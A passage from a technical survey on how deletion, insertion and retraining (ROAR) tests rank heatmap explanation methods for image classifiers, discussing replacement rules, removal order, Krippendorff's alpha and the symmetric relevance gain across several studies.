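In the example above, the additions raise the score by 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 on average. The gradient's order produces the scores 3.6, 5.1, 6.1 and 6.6, which is the worst possible result. The opposite order produces 3.6, 4.1, 5.1 and 6.6. Subtracting the noise would make the proposition true. Noise with a mean of zero would leave the expected score unchanged, so all orders would tie.

The error does not affect the broader claim that the best method depends on the replacement rule, because subtracting a constant already makes the gradient optimal. The proposition also does not describe the noise in the experiments by Picard and colleagues, where the "uniform" rule overwrites a pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. On a linear model, that rule favours $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, which is neither the gradient nor gradient times input.

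### Method rankings on ImageNet

A deep network does not add up independent contributions, so the linear result shows only that the problem can occur. To see whether it does, Picard and colleagues computed heatmaps with more than 15 methods for a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They then scored the heatmaps with different replacement rules, 11 in all:

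- a constant colour, which could be zero, the dataset's mean or median, or a random colour;
- the average colour of the photograph itself;
- uniform or normally distributed noise;
- pixels shuffled over the whole image or within a small area;
- scrambled frequency components, either their strength or their position.

The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably from one rule to the next. The team also tested a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, using nine rules and 6,000 explanations, and again found deletion unreliable. They generated the heatmaps with a software library and left every method at its default settings, so retuning between tests cannot explain the changes in rank.

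Stassin and colleagues measured how much the choice of filling changes the ranking of explanation methods. They tested nine methods and three dummy heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, replacing the removed parts of each image with black, white or one of two kinds of random filling. For each pair of fillings they computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of methods and 0 if they agree on half. When they removed individual pixels, $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that the two fillings disagreed about which method was better in more than 40% of the pairs.

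When Stassin and colleagues removed square patches of 14 × 14 pixels, $\tau$ stayed above 0.85 for all pairs of fillings. So the replacement value matters much less in some procedures than in others. One possible reason is that replacing scattered single pixels adds fine speckle whose effect depends on its colour, whereas replacing a patch removes a whole piece of the object whatever the filling. But a test can be invalid even if its rankings agree across fillings. On the same network, the patch-based test also gave a good rank to one of the dummies, a heatmap of random numbers. Stassin and colleagues advise researchers to test with several fillings, which would reveal whether a ranking depends on the filling but would not detect a wrong ranking that stays the same across fillings.

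Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, removed pixels from single photographs one at a time, using heatmaps from RISE and Grad-CAM. For a photograph of flamingos, RISE did better when they filled the gaps with a blurred copy of the image, and Grad-CAM did better when they used the value that the network receives as zero. They report only individual cases, so the result shows that the ranking can reverse on a real network, but not how often it does.

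Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They used three fixed intensities and one method that avoids filling altogether, *attention masking*, which makes the network leave a patch out of its calculations. These are some of their deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the image | White | Attention masking |
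|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on the replacement rule. The two leading methods do change places, but their scores differ by at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap, so the change could easily be chance. The black column is stronger evidence that the rule matters. There, all the methods score almost the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse, whereas with attention masking it beats random by nearly 0.1. A researcher who used only black replacement would conclude that none of the methods works. The team's "black" lies well outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and replacing almost any patch with it may disturb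 the network so much that the order hardly matters.

### When the method and the test share a reference

In a linear model, a method wins if its reference equals the replacement value. For deep networks, the evidence on this is mixed.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) presents a relative of integrated gradients that needs a reference image at both ends of its calculation. The paper uses the test from *RISE*, which deletes with black and inserts into a blurred image. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the method had a deletion score of 0.254 and an insertion score of 0.779 with black references at both ends. With black at one end and a setting labelled "G" at the other, the scores improved to 0.218 and 1.130. (The insertion score can exceed 1 because it uses unbounded network outputs.) In the paper's main comparison, Grad-CAM has an insertion score of 0.897 and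 RISE 0.849, so the choice of reference could move the new method from behind both of them to well ahead on insertion.

The paper attributes the gain to "G" matching the test's blurred image. But the main text defines "G" as Gaussian random values, and only the appendix treats it as a Gaussian blur. If the main text is right, the references did not match and the gain must have another cause.

The flamingo photograph in the study by Brunke and colleagues contradicts the linear prediction. RISE builds its heatmap by covering parts of the image with the value the network receives as zero. On this photograph, RISE lost to Grad-CAM when the test used that same value and won when the test used blur.

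Kakati and Puhan (2026) provide a larger counterexample in *MambaLIFT*. They tested explanations of VMamba, a vision network, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their score is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve, with the mean colour as the replacement value. On the smaller of two networks, integrated gradients scored 0.42 with the mean colour as its reference and 2.54 with random-noise references, which did not match the test. On the larger network, the scores were 0.49 and 2.68.

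Part of this gap may come from averaging, since the noise version combines four heatmaps and the other version uses one. Kakati and Puhan also rank pixels by absolute value, while the linear result requires ranking them by signed value, but they do this for both versions of integrated gradients. A matching reference evidently does not outweigh everything else that affects a deep network's heatmap.

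Kakati and Puhan's main result still depends on the filling. Their method, MambaLIFT, beats a version of LRP on both networks when the mean colour fills the gaps, by 4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller network and by 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger one. With a blurred filling, they claim only that it is no worse on the smaller network and equivalent on the larger one. They named the mean colour as the primary rule before the final test, which protects against selective reporting but does not make the mean colour the right standard.

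### Why insertion rankings are steadier

In the ImageNet study by Picard and colleagues, changing the replacement rule affected the insertion ranking much less than the deletion ranking. The linear model does not predict this difference, because in that model the same order is best for both scores. Picard and colleagues attribute the difference to the images that insertion relies on.

Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of filling. They measured how unusual such an image is for the evaluated model by computing the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. They found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score comes from images that are still fairly normal. In their account, a heatmap does well on insertion if it makes the image resemble the training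 data in as few steps as possible. That requirement is much the same whatever the filling, which would explain why the ranking is steady.

Picard and colleagues marked the steps in which each curve accumulates 80% of its area, a cut-off they chose, then looked at how unusual the images at those steps were. The steps that contribute most of the area need not determine the ranking. Deletion scores are high at the beginning because most of the photograph is still there, so those steps add a lot of area for every method. Only differences between the methods affect their order, and these may arise later, when the images are less normal. The finding is therefore a good reason to distrust insertion but a weaker reason to trust deletion.

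Their explanation for insertion's stability is also an interpretation, which they did not test separately. Insertion depended more on the replacement value with the Vision Transformer than with the ResNet50, and they suggest that the network's architecture and training are responsible. A researcher who chose insertion because it was stable on one network could not count on it being stable on another.

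### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues concluded from these results that a replacement should remove information and keep the image close to the training data, two requirements that the 2015 appendix had also named. They measured the first by how far the network's class outputs fall as the replacement covers more of the image, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the existing rules, those that removed more information also produced images farther from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

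The conflict arises because a mild blur keeps the image normal and recognisable to the network but leaves much of the evidence in place, while a black square or a patch of noise destroys the evidence but adds something that rarely occurs in photographs. Picard and colleagues found that a ResNet50 assigned some images made entirely of filling to a class with high confidence. A score measured near the end of a deletion curve can therefore include evidence that came from the filling.

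One possible solution is to have a generative model fill the gap with a plausible continuation of the surroundings, but Picard and colleagues object that this can count against a faithful heatmap. They use a version of a well-known example by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which a classifier recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. A faithful heatmap marks the snow. When the experimenter removes it, the generative model fills the gap with new snow to match the snow around it, so the classifier's score doesn't change and the heatmap gets a bad deletion score.

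An unfaithful heatmap that marks the dog does no better, because the generative model fills the dog's outline with snow too, which adds to the evidence. Neither curve falls, so the test cannot distinguish the two heatmaps. In a second example, Picard and colleagues removed two sets of pixels from the same photograph, one random and one structured. The generative model restored the same content each time, so the deletion scores would be nearly the same.

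When the generated filling can reconstruct the snow in one corner from the rest of the picture, the curve stays flat. This correctly shows that the corner adds little information to the rest of the picture, but a heatmap is supposed to show what the classifier used, and the classifier used the snow. The test would mislead most when people want an explanation to reveal that a model relies on the background.

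### A replacement image made for one network

Picard and colleagues conclude that the filling should depend on the evaluated model but not on the individual photograph. They construct it by optimisation. One can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. They fix the strengths $A$ at their average over the dataset, which keeps the result somewhat natural, and adjust the positions $\varphi$ to solve

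$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(A e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the wave patterns into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The aim is to find an image that makes this layer output only zeros. The final scores then come from the network's constant terms alone, and in that sense the image is empty for that network. The team produced such images for nine networks. The images look very different from one another, which supports the view that no single colour or texture is empty for every network.

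This filling achieved a better compromise on the two measures than the existing rules, which is not very surprising because the optimisation works almost directly on both. Setting the last features to zero pushes the class outputs towards their constant terms and, as Picard and colleagues point out, also limits the distance to the nearest training image. The filling is optimised on its own, whereas the images in a deletion curve mostly show part of the photograph next to part of the pattern. Nothing in the construction ensures that the network treats the boundary between them as ordinary.

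They also acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best solution and that a different starting point could produce a different image. The linear example shows why that matters. Filling with zeros takes its score from 3.6 to 0, and so does filling with $(-1, 1, 1)$, because $-3 + 1 + 2 = 0$. Both fillings are therefore empty if judged by the final score. With zeros, the best order is 2, 3, 1. With $(-1, 1, 1)$, the drops are 3.6, 1.0 and −1.0, so the best order is 1, 2, 3.

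Requiring the last layer to output zeros is stricter than constraining one score, and the fixed wave strengths narrow the choice further. But Picard and colleagues do not show that only one image meets both requirements, or that all the images that do would rank the methods the same way. Two fillings can give similar scores and still rank the methods differently. When Brunke and colleagues covered whole real photographs with blur or with the network's zero value, the probability of the original class was close to zero with both, yet for the flamingos RISE was better with one filling and Grad-CAM with the other.

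## Opposite removal orders, opposite rankings

A faithful heatmap should do well whether the experimenter removes the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. In a linear model, the two tests always agree on which of two heatmaps is better if removal continues until no pixels are left. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) found that on a real network the two tests can give nearly opposite rankings.

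### Four explanation methods and an edge detector

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They computed heatmaps with four methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, a fast approximation of SHAP, and *deep Taylor decomposition*, a relative of LRP that gives no pixel a negative value. On this network, gradient times input is equivalent to LRP's $\epsilon$ rule.

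They added an edge detector, which marks the places where a photograph's colour or brightness changes abruptly. It uses only the photograph, not the network, so its maps cannot show what the network used. They included it because its maps look similar to those of several explanation methods.

For each of the 10,000 test images, Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. They replaced the pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours. One pixel covers about 0.1% of an image, close to the share covered by a 9 × 9 square in the 2015 comparison. They also scored 100 random removal orders per image as a control.

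Their score was AOPC. With the least relevant pixels first, a low AOPC counts as better, because removing unimportant pixels should do little harm.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if the mean colour replaced them, and SHAP scored best if random colours did. The edge detector did badly. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking was the same for both replacements. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

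Tomsett and colleagues call the two rankings opposite, though they are not exactly reversed, since with random colours SHAP beats sensitivity analysis in both orders. A method that never runs the network did best on the least-relevant-first test, which should measure faithfulness to that network. A good score on this test therefore cannot show on its own that a heatmap describes the model.

### Flat areas, negative values and fragile images

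Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of the reversal to how edge-like heatmaps treat flat areas. An edge detector gives low values to large blocks of uniform colour, such as sky. Replacing those pixels with the mean colour removes little that helps identify the object, so the score stays high and the edge detector looks good.

The same maps do badly when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because giving every pixel along an edge the mean colour leaves a line in the same place with a different contrast. Random colours break up the line more thoroughly, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did better in this order when random colours were used.

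Their other explanation concerns negative values, which gradient times input and SHAP give to pixels they treat as evidence against the class. Least-relevant-first removal starts with the most negative pixels, and removing them should raise the score. But the network assigned a probability above 0.99 to its chosen class for 59% of the test images, so the score for those images could hardly rise. Replacing the pixels can still lower the score, and both methods did worse than a random order. When Tomsett and colleagues looked only at the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, the methods with negative values beat the random order.

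That comparison supports the explanation, but the explanation can't account for the whole reversal. Sensitivity analysis has no negative values, yet it must also have done worse than random, because the reported ranking leaves it fourth place, between SHAP and gradient times input.

Stopping early may also contribute to the opposite rankings, because a short removal tests only one end of the heatmap's ranking. In the toy case, regions A, B, C and D contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first heatmap ranks them A, B, D, C, with an error only at the bottom, and the second ranks them B, A, C, D, with an error only at the top. After two removals with the most relevant regions first, the first heatmap has the better AOPC, 0.37 to 0.33. With the least relevant first, a lower AOPC is better, and the second heatmap wins by 0.13 to 0.17. The tests disagree even though the contributions are additive,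 and removing all four regions produces a tie in both tests. Tomsett and colleagues stopped after about a tenth of the pixels, so their two tests covered different parts of each heatmap.

The photographs also affect both scores. For every method, images with a high AOPC in one removal order tended to have a high AOPC in the other, with correlations from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Since a high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, images that made a method look good on one test tended to make it look bad on the other. Heatmaps for frog images, for example, generally scored better than those for other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first. A plausible reason is that the network loses confidence in some images quickly, whichever pixels are removed.

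### Agreement from image to image

A method ranking based on averages can hide disagreement between images. To measure this, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that puts the explanation methods in order of their scores, and computed *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

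Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $\alpha$ is 1 when every image produces the same ranking, since $D_o$ is then zero, and about 0 when the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, the version of $\alpha$ for ranked data equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images' rankings.

These are the values after 100 removals:

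| Removal order | Replacement | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Mean colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Most relevant first | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | Mean colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Least relevant first | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat $\alpha$ values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliable ratings, and the highest value in the study was only 0.48. Including the edge detector raised $\alpha$ for most-relevant-first removal because it ranked poorly on most images. Adding a very weak competitor can easily raise $\alpha$ in this way, so the values without the edge detector are more informative about the choice between real explanation methods.

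The case of two methods makes the scale easier to read. If method A beats method B on a share $p$ of a large set of images, then

$$\alpha = (2p-1)^2.$$

An even split gives an $\alpha$ of 0. A has to win on about 68% of the images to reach 0.13, 80% to reach 0.37, and 90% to reach 0.65. With four methods, no single share describes the result, but the comparison shows that an $\alpha$ of 0.37 is compatible with a fairly clear majority, so "unreliable" does not necessarily mean that the rankings are close to random.

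A low $\alpha$ also has several possible causes. The test may be noisy. Two methods may be almost equally good, so tiny differences decide their order. Or one method may work better on some images and another on others, in which case even a perfect test would have a low $\alpha$. Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid measure must be reliable, but a valid measure needs a high $\alpha$ only if the true order of the methods is the same for every image, which nobody has shown.

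A higher $\alpha$ also doesn't make a test valid. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings became more consistent across images as removal continued, with the mean-colour $\alpha$ rising from 0.05 after 20 pixels to 0.24 after 100, but the edge detector still ranked first.

### "Better" for one heatmap

With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the average scores in this study were narrow enough to be barely visible in the plots. A narrow interval means that another sample of similar images would probably have nearly the same average, but it is very little help in predicting the score of a single image.

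Suppose method A's AOPC is 0.02 higher than method B's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. With 10,000 images, the standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.002$, so the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 0.016 to 0.024, and A's average lead is statistically significant. But if the differences are normally distributed, A scores better on only 54% of the images, and $\alpha$ is below 0.01.

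A method can even have the better average while losing on most images. If A wins by 0.11 on 40% of the images and loses by 0.04 on the other 60%, its average lead is again 0.02.

Someone with a single heatmap can therefore conclude little from its method having the best average. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the fidelity of a method from that of an individual explanation, and point out that people often want to know the latter. The share of images on which one method beats the other would be more useful to such a person than the average lead, but it still would not show that their heatmap is right.

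*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) reports this share for two closely related methods. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity with its activity for one reference image. DeepSHAP averages over several references and takes much more computing time. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most of the paper's measures. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. So even if "better" means "better on most images", which method is better can depend on the dataset.

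### How far the result extends

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present the results only as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable and inconsistent. They advise researchers to run the same checks on their own models and data.

Gevaert and colleagues did this for 14 explanation methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. For most measures $\alpha$ was low, and the highest values were mostly on the two datasets of small greyscale images. The inconsistency between images is therefore probably not specific to the CIFAR-10 network.

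However, they found strong negative correlations between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first scores. They concluded that the two removal orders are largely redundant, so researchers could save time by running only one.

Their correlations don't support that advice if the goal is to rank methods. They computed each correlation across images, separately for each method, and then averaged over the methods. If some property of the images affects both scores, the correlation can be strong even when the two orders rank the methods differently. Tomsett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the scores from the two orders for SHAP and still got conflicting method rankings.

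### Four tests and two answers

The disagreement might come from a poor choice of filling. Rong and colleagues claimed in 2022 that the two orders agree with a filling method they call ROAD. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, instead kept a range of fillings and changed the way of combining the scores. They open with a comparison of three explanation methods under two fillings. One filling takes the missing content from a random training image. The other has a diffusion model, a type of generative model, invent content that fits the surroundings. These are the method rankings, best first:

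| Removal order | Content from a training image | Content from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Least relevant first | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated gradients comes first in two tests and last in the other two. Its position reverses when either the filling or the removal order changes, but not when both change. LRP beats the plain gradient in all four tests, so the choice of test does not reverse every comparison.

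### A score for the replacement rule

Blücher and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call the *reference-out-of-model-scope score*, or R-OMS. It is computed by removing regions in random order, without using any explanation method, and averaging the model's score for the class it predicted on the intact image. R-OMS is high when the model still predicts that class with much of the image missing, and low when almost any replacement disrupts that prediction.

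Filling with content from training images had a low R-OMS, although each patch comes from a real photograph. The network receives parts of two unrelated pictures and can no longer use what remains of the original. The diffusion model had the highest R-OMS throughout. Mean-colour filling did better with a few large regions than with many small ones, while the reverse was true of the diffusion model.

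Blücher and colleagues interpret a high R-OMS as a sign that the model's responses to altered images are reliable. They also tested a vision transformer, which can process an image with some patches left out. Leaving patches out and filling them with the diffusion model produced similar R-OMS scores and similar activity inside the network. Since omission adds no artificial content, this similarity is evidence that the diffusion model replaces patches naturally.

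But R-OMS cannot distinguish a filling that removes information cleanly from one that removes hardly any. A filling that left the photograph unchanged would score very high, and so would a diffusion model that put back the snow behind the husky. A high R-OMS is therefore evidence that the filling does not confuse the model, but not that it has removed the information.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

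The random order also sets a limit on how much a good heatmap can achieve. Write $M$ for a method's average score with the most relevant regions first, $L$ for its average with the least relevant first, and $R$ for the average with a random order, which is the R-OMS. Blücher and colleagues define two gains over the random order:

$$\mathrm{MRG} = R - M, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = L - R.$$

If the model's score lies between 0 and 1, the gain is at most $R$ when the most relevant regions are removed first and at most $1-R$ when the least relevant are removed first. Suppose a harsh filling makes the score fall almost immediately for any order, so that $R$ is 0.1. Even an ideal heatmap can then gain at most 0.1 with the most relevant regions removed first, but up to 0.9 with the least relevant removed first. A gentle filling with a high $R$ has the opposite effect. The measured spread between explanation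 methods followed this pattern, with a correlation with R-OMS of 0.88 for most-relevant-first removal and −0.92 for least-relevant-first removal.

Adding the gains gives the *symmetric relevance gain*, or SRG:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{MRG} + \mathrm{LRG} = L - M.$$

The random-order score $R$ cancels out, so the maximum SRG is 1 for any $R$, and the filling no longer limits it. A random heatmap has an expected SRG of zero. SRG is the area between the two removal curves, which Samek and colleagues had already used in 2015 to compare replacement rules. If insertion and deletion use the same filling, SRG also equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

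The subtraction also removes part of the effect of fragile images. If a photograph's score drops quickly in either removal order, both $L$ and $M$ are low, and taking their difference keeps this fragility from counting for or against the heatmap.

Cancelling $R$ cannot by itself explain why method rankings become more stable, because $R$ is the same for every method within a test and subtracting it changes no ranking. The stability must come from adding two scores with different spreads. With a harsh filling, the methods differ most in $L$, so least-relevant-first removal largely determines how they rank on the sum. With a gentle filling, they differ most in $M$, so most-relevant-first removal does. In the table of four tests, these are the two tests that agree, with LRP first, the gradient second and integrated gradients last.

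This weighting makes sense if a large spread means that a test is informative, but a large spread can also come from a bias that affects some methods more than others. On CIFAR-10, the edge detector stood out in one removal order because it puts flat areas at the bottom of its ranking. Blücher and colleagues compared methods against a random order but not against an edge detector, so their experiment doesn't show whether SRG would protect against that bias.

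### Forty ways to run the test

They tested SRG in 40 set-ups, which combine:

- five fillings, namely the dataset's mean colour, content from a training image, a colour taken from the photograph itself, interpolation from nearby pixels, and a diffusion model;
- four numbers of regions per image, namely 25, 100, 500 and 5,000;
- two versions of the ResNet50 network that differ in how their developers trained them.

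In each set-up they ranked six explanation methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. Across the 40 set-ups, most-relevant-first removal produced 17 different rankings, least-relevant-first removal produced 23, and SRG produced 7. Under SRG, the rankings disagreed only about neighbouring methods and those near the bottom, whereas with either removal order alone, the top-ranked method could change between set-ups.

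Counting different rankings is a crude way to measure stability, because a swap between two nearly equal methods counts as much as a complete reversal. But Blücher and colleagues also report the variance of LRP's own score across the set-ups, which was 0.0110 for MRG, 0.0128 for LRG and 0.0005 for SRG. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between MRG and LRG, so a set-up that lowered one raised the other by nearly the same amount. This is strong evidence that much of the variation in each single score comes from the overall harshness of the test, which SRG removes.

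They conclude that SRG breaks the connection between the test and the filling and resolves the disagreement. Their appendix contains evidence against the first claim. They computed Shapley values with four fillings and tested each version with all four. Measured by SRG, the version that used interpolation came first in the test that also used interpolation and last in the other three.

In the interpolation test, the matching version had an SRG of 0.47 and the mean-colour version had 0.40. With most-relevant-first removal alone, the matching version led by only 0.011. In this comparison, SRG therefore depends more on whether the filling matches than the most-relevant-first score does.

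Blücher and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of matching fillings, but point out that even the worst version of Shapley values, at 0.40, beat the best competitors from other families, LRP at 0.35 and a method that removes one region at a time at 0.33. This is a fair defence of the comparison between Shapley values and LRP. It doesn't help a researcher choose among Shapley values with different fillings, because the test's own filling determines that result.

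Even when researchers combine the two removal orders, they still have to decide where negative values, which are evidence against the class, belong in the ranking. This choice affects the score. In the same test, gradient times input scored 0.05 when the researchers ranked regions by signed value and 0.19 when they ranked them by absolute value.

### More methods and different fillings

Picard and colleagues, who found deletion rankings unstable, also tested SRG in an appendix. They computed it for 12 explanation methods and 10 replacement rules, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, and the ranking of methods still changed with the replacement rule. In the appendix they call SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion, but in the main text they say, more mildly, that it does not entirely solve the problem.

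They think their result differs from the earlier one because Blücher and colleagues did not include filling rules that remove a lot of information. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, since filling with content from training images made the score for the original class fall steeply.

The two groups measure removal differently, however. Picard and colleagues measure how far all the network's class outputs fall. Content from another photograph can destroy the evidence for a husky while adding evidence for a teapot, so it may count as strong removal in the SRG study but weak removal by Picard and colleagues' measure. Picard and colleagues also generally used noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies, none of which are among the SRG study's five fillings.

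The two results are also hard to compare because the studies rank different numbers of methods. Twelve methods form 66 pairs that can swap places, whereas six methods and a random order form 21. Even if every pair were equally stable in both studies, the larger study would show more changes. Picard and colleagues plot their SRG rankings but report no count or correlation, so "as unstable" is a judgement by eye. That judgement is good evidence that some dependence remains, but weak evidence that SRG brings no improvement.

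The linear model with weights $(3, 1, 2)$ and input $(0.2, 2.0, 0.5)$, for which the plain gradient and gradient times input give opposite rankings, shows why some dependence has to remain. These are the random-order score and the SRG of each method:

| Replacement | $R$ | SRG of the plain gradient | SRG of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.80 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Own value minus 0.1 | 3.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

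The random-order score changes from 1.80 to 3.30, and SRG is correctly unaffected. But the top-ranked method under SRG still changes, as it does under the deletion score. Subtracting the curves for opposite removal orders doesn't prevent this, because both curves use the same filling. In a linear model with complete removal, the two orders already rank the methods the same way, so SRG gives that ranking too.

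SRG therefore removes the filling's effect on how fast the score falls overall, but not its effect on which parts of the image count as important. The first effect apparently caused most of the disagreement in the 40 set-ups. With other methods and fillings, the second can be large enough to change the ranking.

Researchers who accept SRG as the solution may no longer check for this. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) describes SRG as more reliable than either removal order and uses it to compare explanation methods on three ImageNet networks. The only filling it uses is the mean colour of the image. Testing a second filling would show whether the ranking of methods depends on that choice.

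A combined score can also hide the fact that its two parts rank the methods in opposite orders. In one comparison in *Learn to Rank*, a version of the paper's own method has the better deletion score (0.106 against 0.137 for a rival called TIS), while TIS has the better insertion score (0.556 against 0.527). Subtracting deletion from insertion puts the paper's method ahead by 0.420 to 0.419. Readers who see only these combined scores would think the methods are almost equal and miss that each is clearly ahead on one test.

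## Retraining the model after removal

The tests described so far run altered images through a network trained on intact ones. The score may fall because the removal destroyed evidence, or because the network handles images with missing parts poorly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training a new network on the altered images.

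Their results for random removal show how much a network's accuracy depends on whether it was trained on similar pictures. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently still held most of the information, so lost information can't have been the main cause of the original network's drop in accuracy.

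### The ROAR procedure

Hooker and colleagues call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each copy, train a new network of the same design from random starting weights.
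4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts as better for the heatmaps.

They trained five networks on each copy and averaged the results. Besides ImageNet, they used Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). With a random 90% of pixels replaced, retrained networks still reached 68.37% accuracy on Food-101 (84.54% on intact images) and 38.12% on Birdsnap (66.65% on intact images).

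Hooker and colleagues made heatmaps with three basic methods: the gradient, integrated gradients and *guided backpropagation*, which computes a gradient but blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. They also applied SmoothGrad to each method, using 15 noisy copies of an image, as well as two variants. *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares the values before averaging, and *VarGrad* takes their variance. A random order and an edge detector served as controls.

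These are some of the ImageNet accuracies. The last column comes from a reverse test in which the researchers kept only the top-ranked pixels and retrained the model.

| Heatmap | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
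| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from the gradient | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad, from the gradient | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the three basic methods do no better than random, and that plain SmoothGrad does not help. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin on all three datasets. The full results contain a few exceptions when only a small share of the pixels is removed. For example, guided backpropagation does slightly better than random on every dataset when 10% of the pixels are removed.

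The two winning methods come last in the reverse test, with VarGrad ten points below random. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because it separates the methods less clearly, but it shows that the two removal orders still rank the methods differently after retraining.

A likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, which leaves some pixels in every part of the picture. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) measured the effect of shape on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, without using heatmaps. Retrained networks reached 61.95% accuracy after the removal of a random 90% of the pixels, but only 5.33% after the removal of one randomly placed rectangle of the same size. The rectangle would therefore score very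 well as an explanation under ROAR, even though it was placed at random.

### When a duplicate feature replaces the original

Retraining brings the altered images into the training distribution, but it produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose each example in a dataset has three features, each −1 or 1. Features 1 and 2 always equal the label, and feature 3 is set by a coin flip. The original network uses only feature 1.

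A correct heatmap assigns all the relevance to feature 1, so the order of features 2 and 3 is arbitrary. A false heatmap ranks feature 2 first. The table shows the accuracy after removing 0, 1, 2 and 3 features.

| Order of removal | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (correct) | 100%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 50% |
| 2, 1, 3 (false) | 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% |

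Without retraining, the correct heatmap scores better because removing feature 1 takes away everything the network used. With retraining, the new network learns to use feature 2, a copy of feature 1, so accuracy holds. The false heatmap then scores better because its order removes both copies sooner. The retrained comparison would have been a tie if the correct heatmap had put feature 2 before feature 3.

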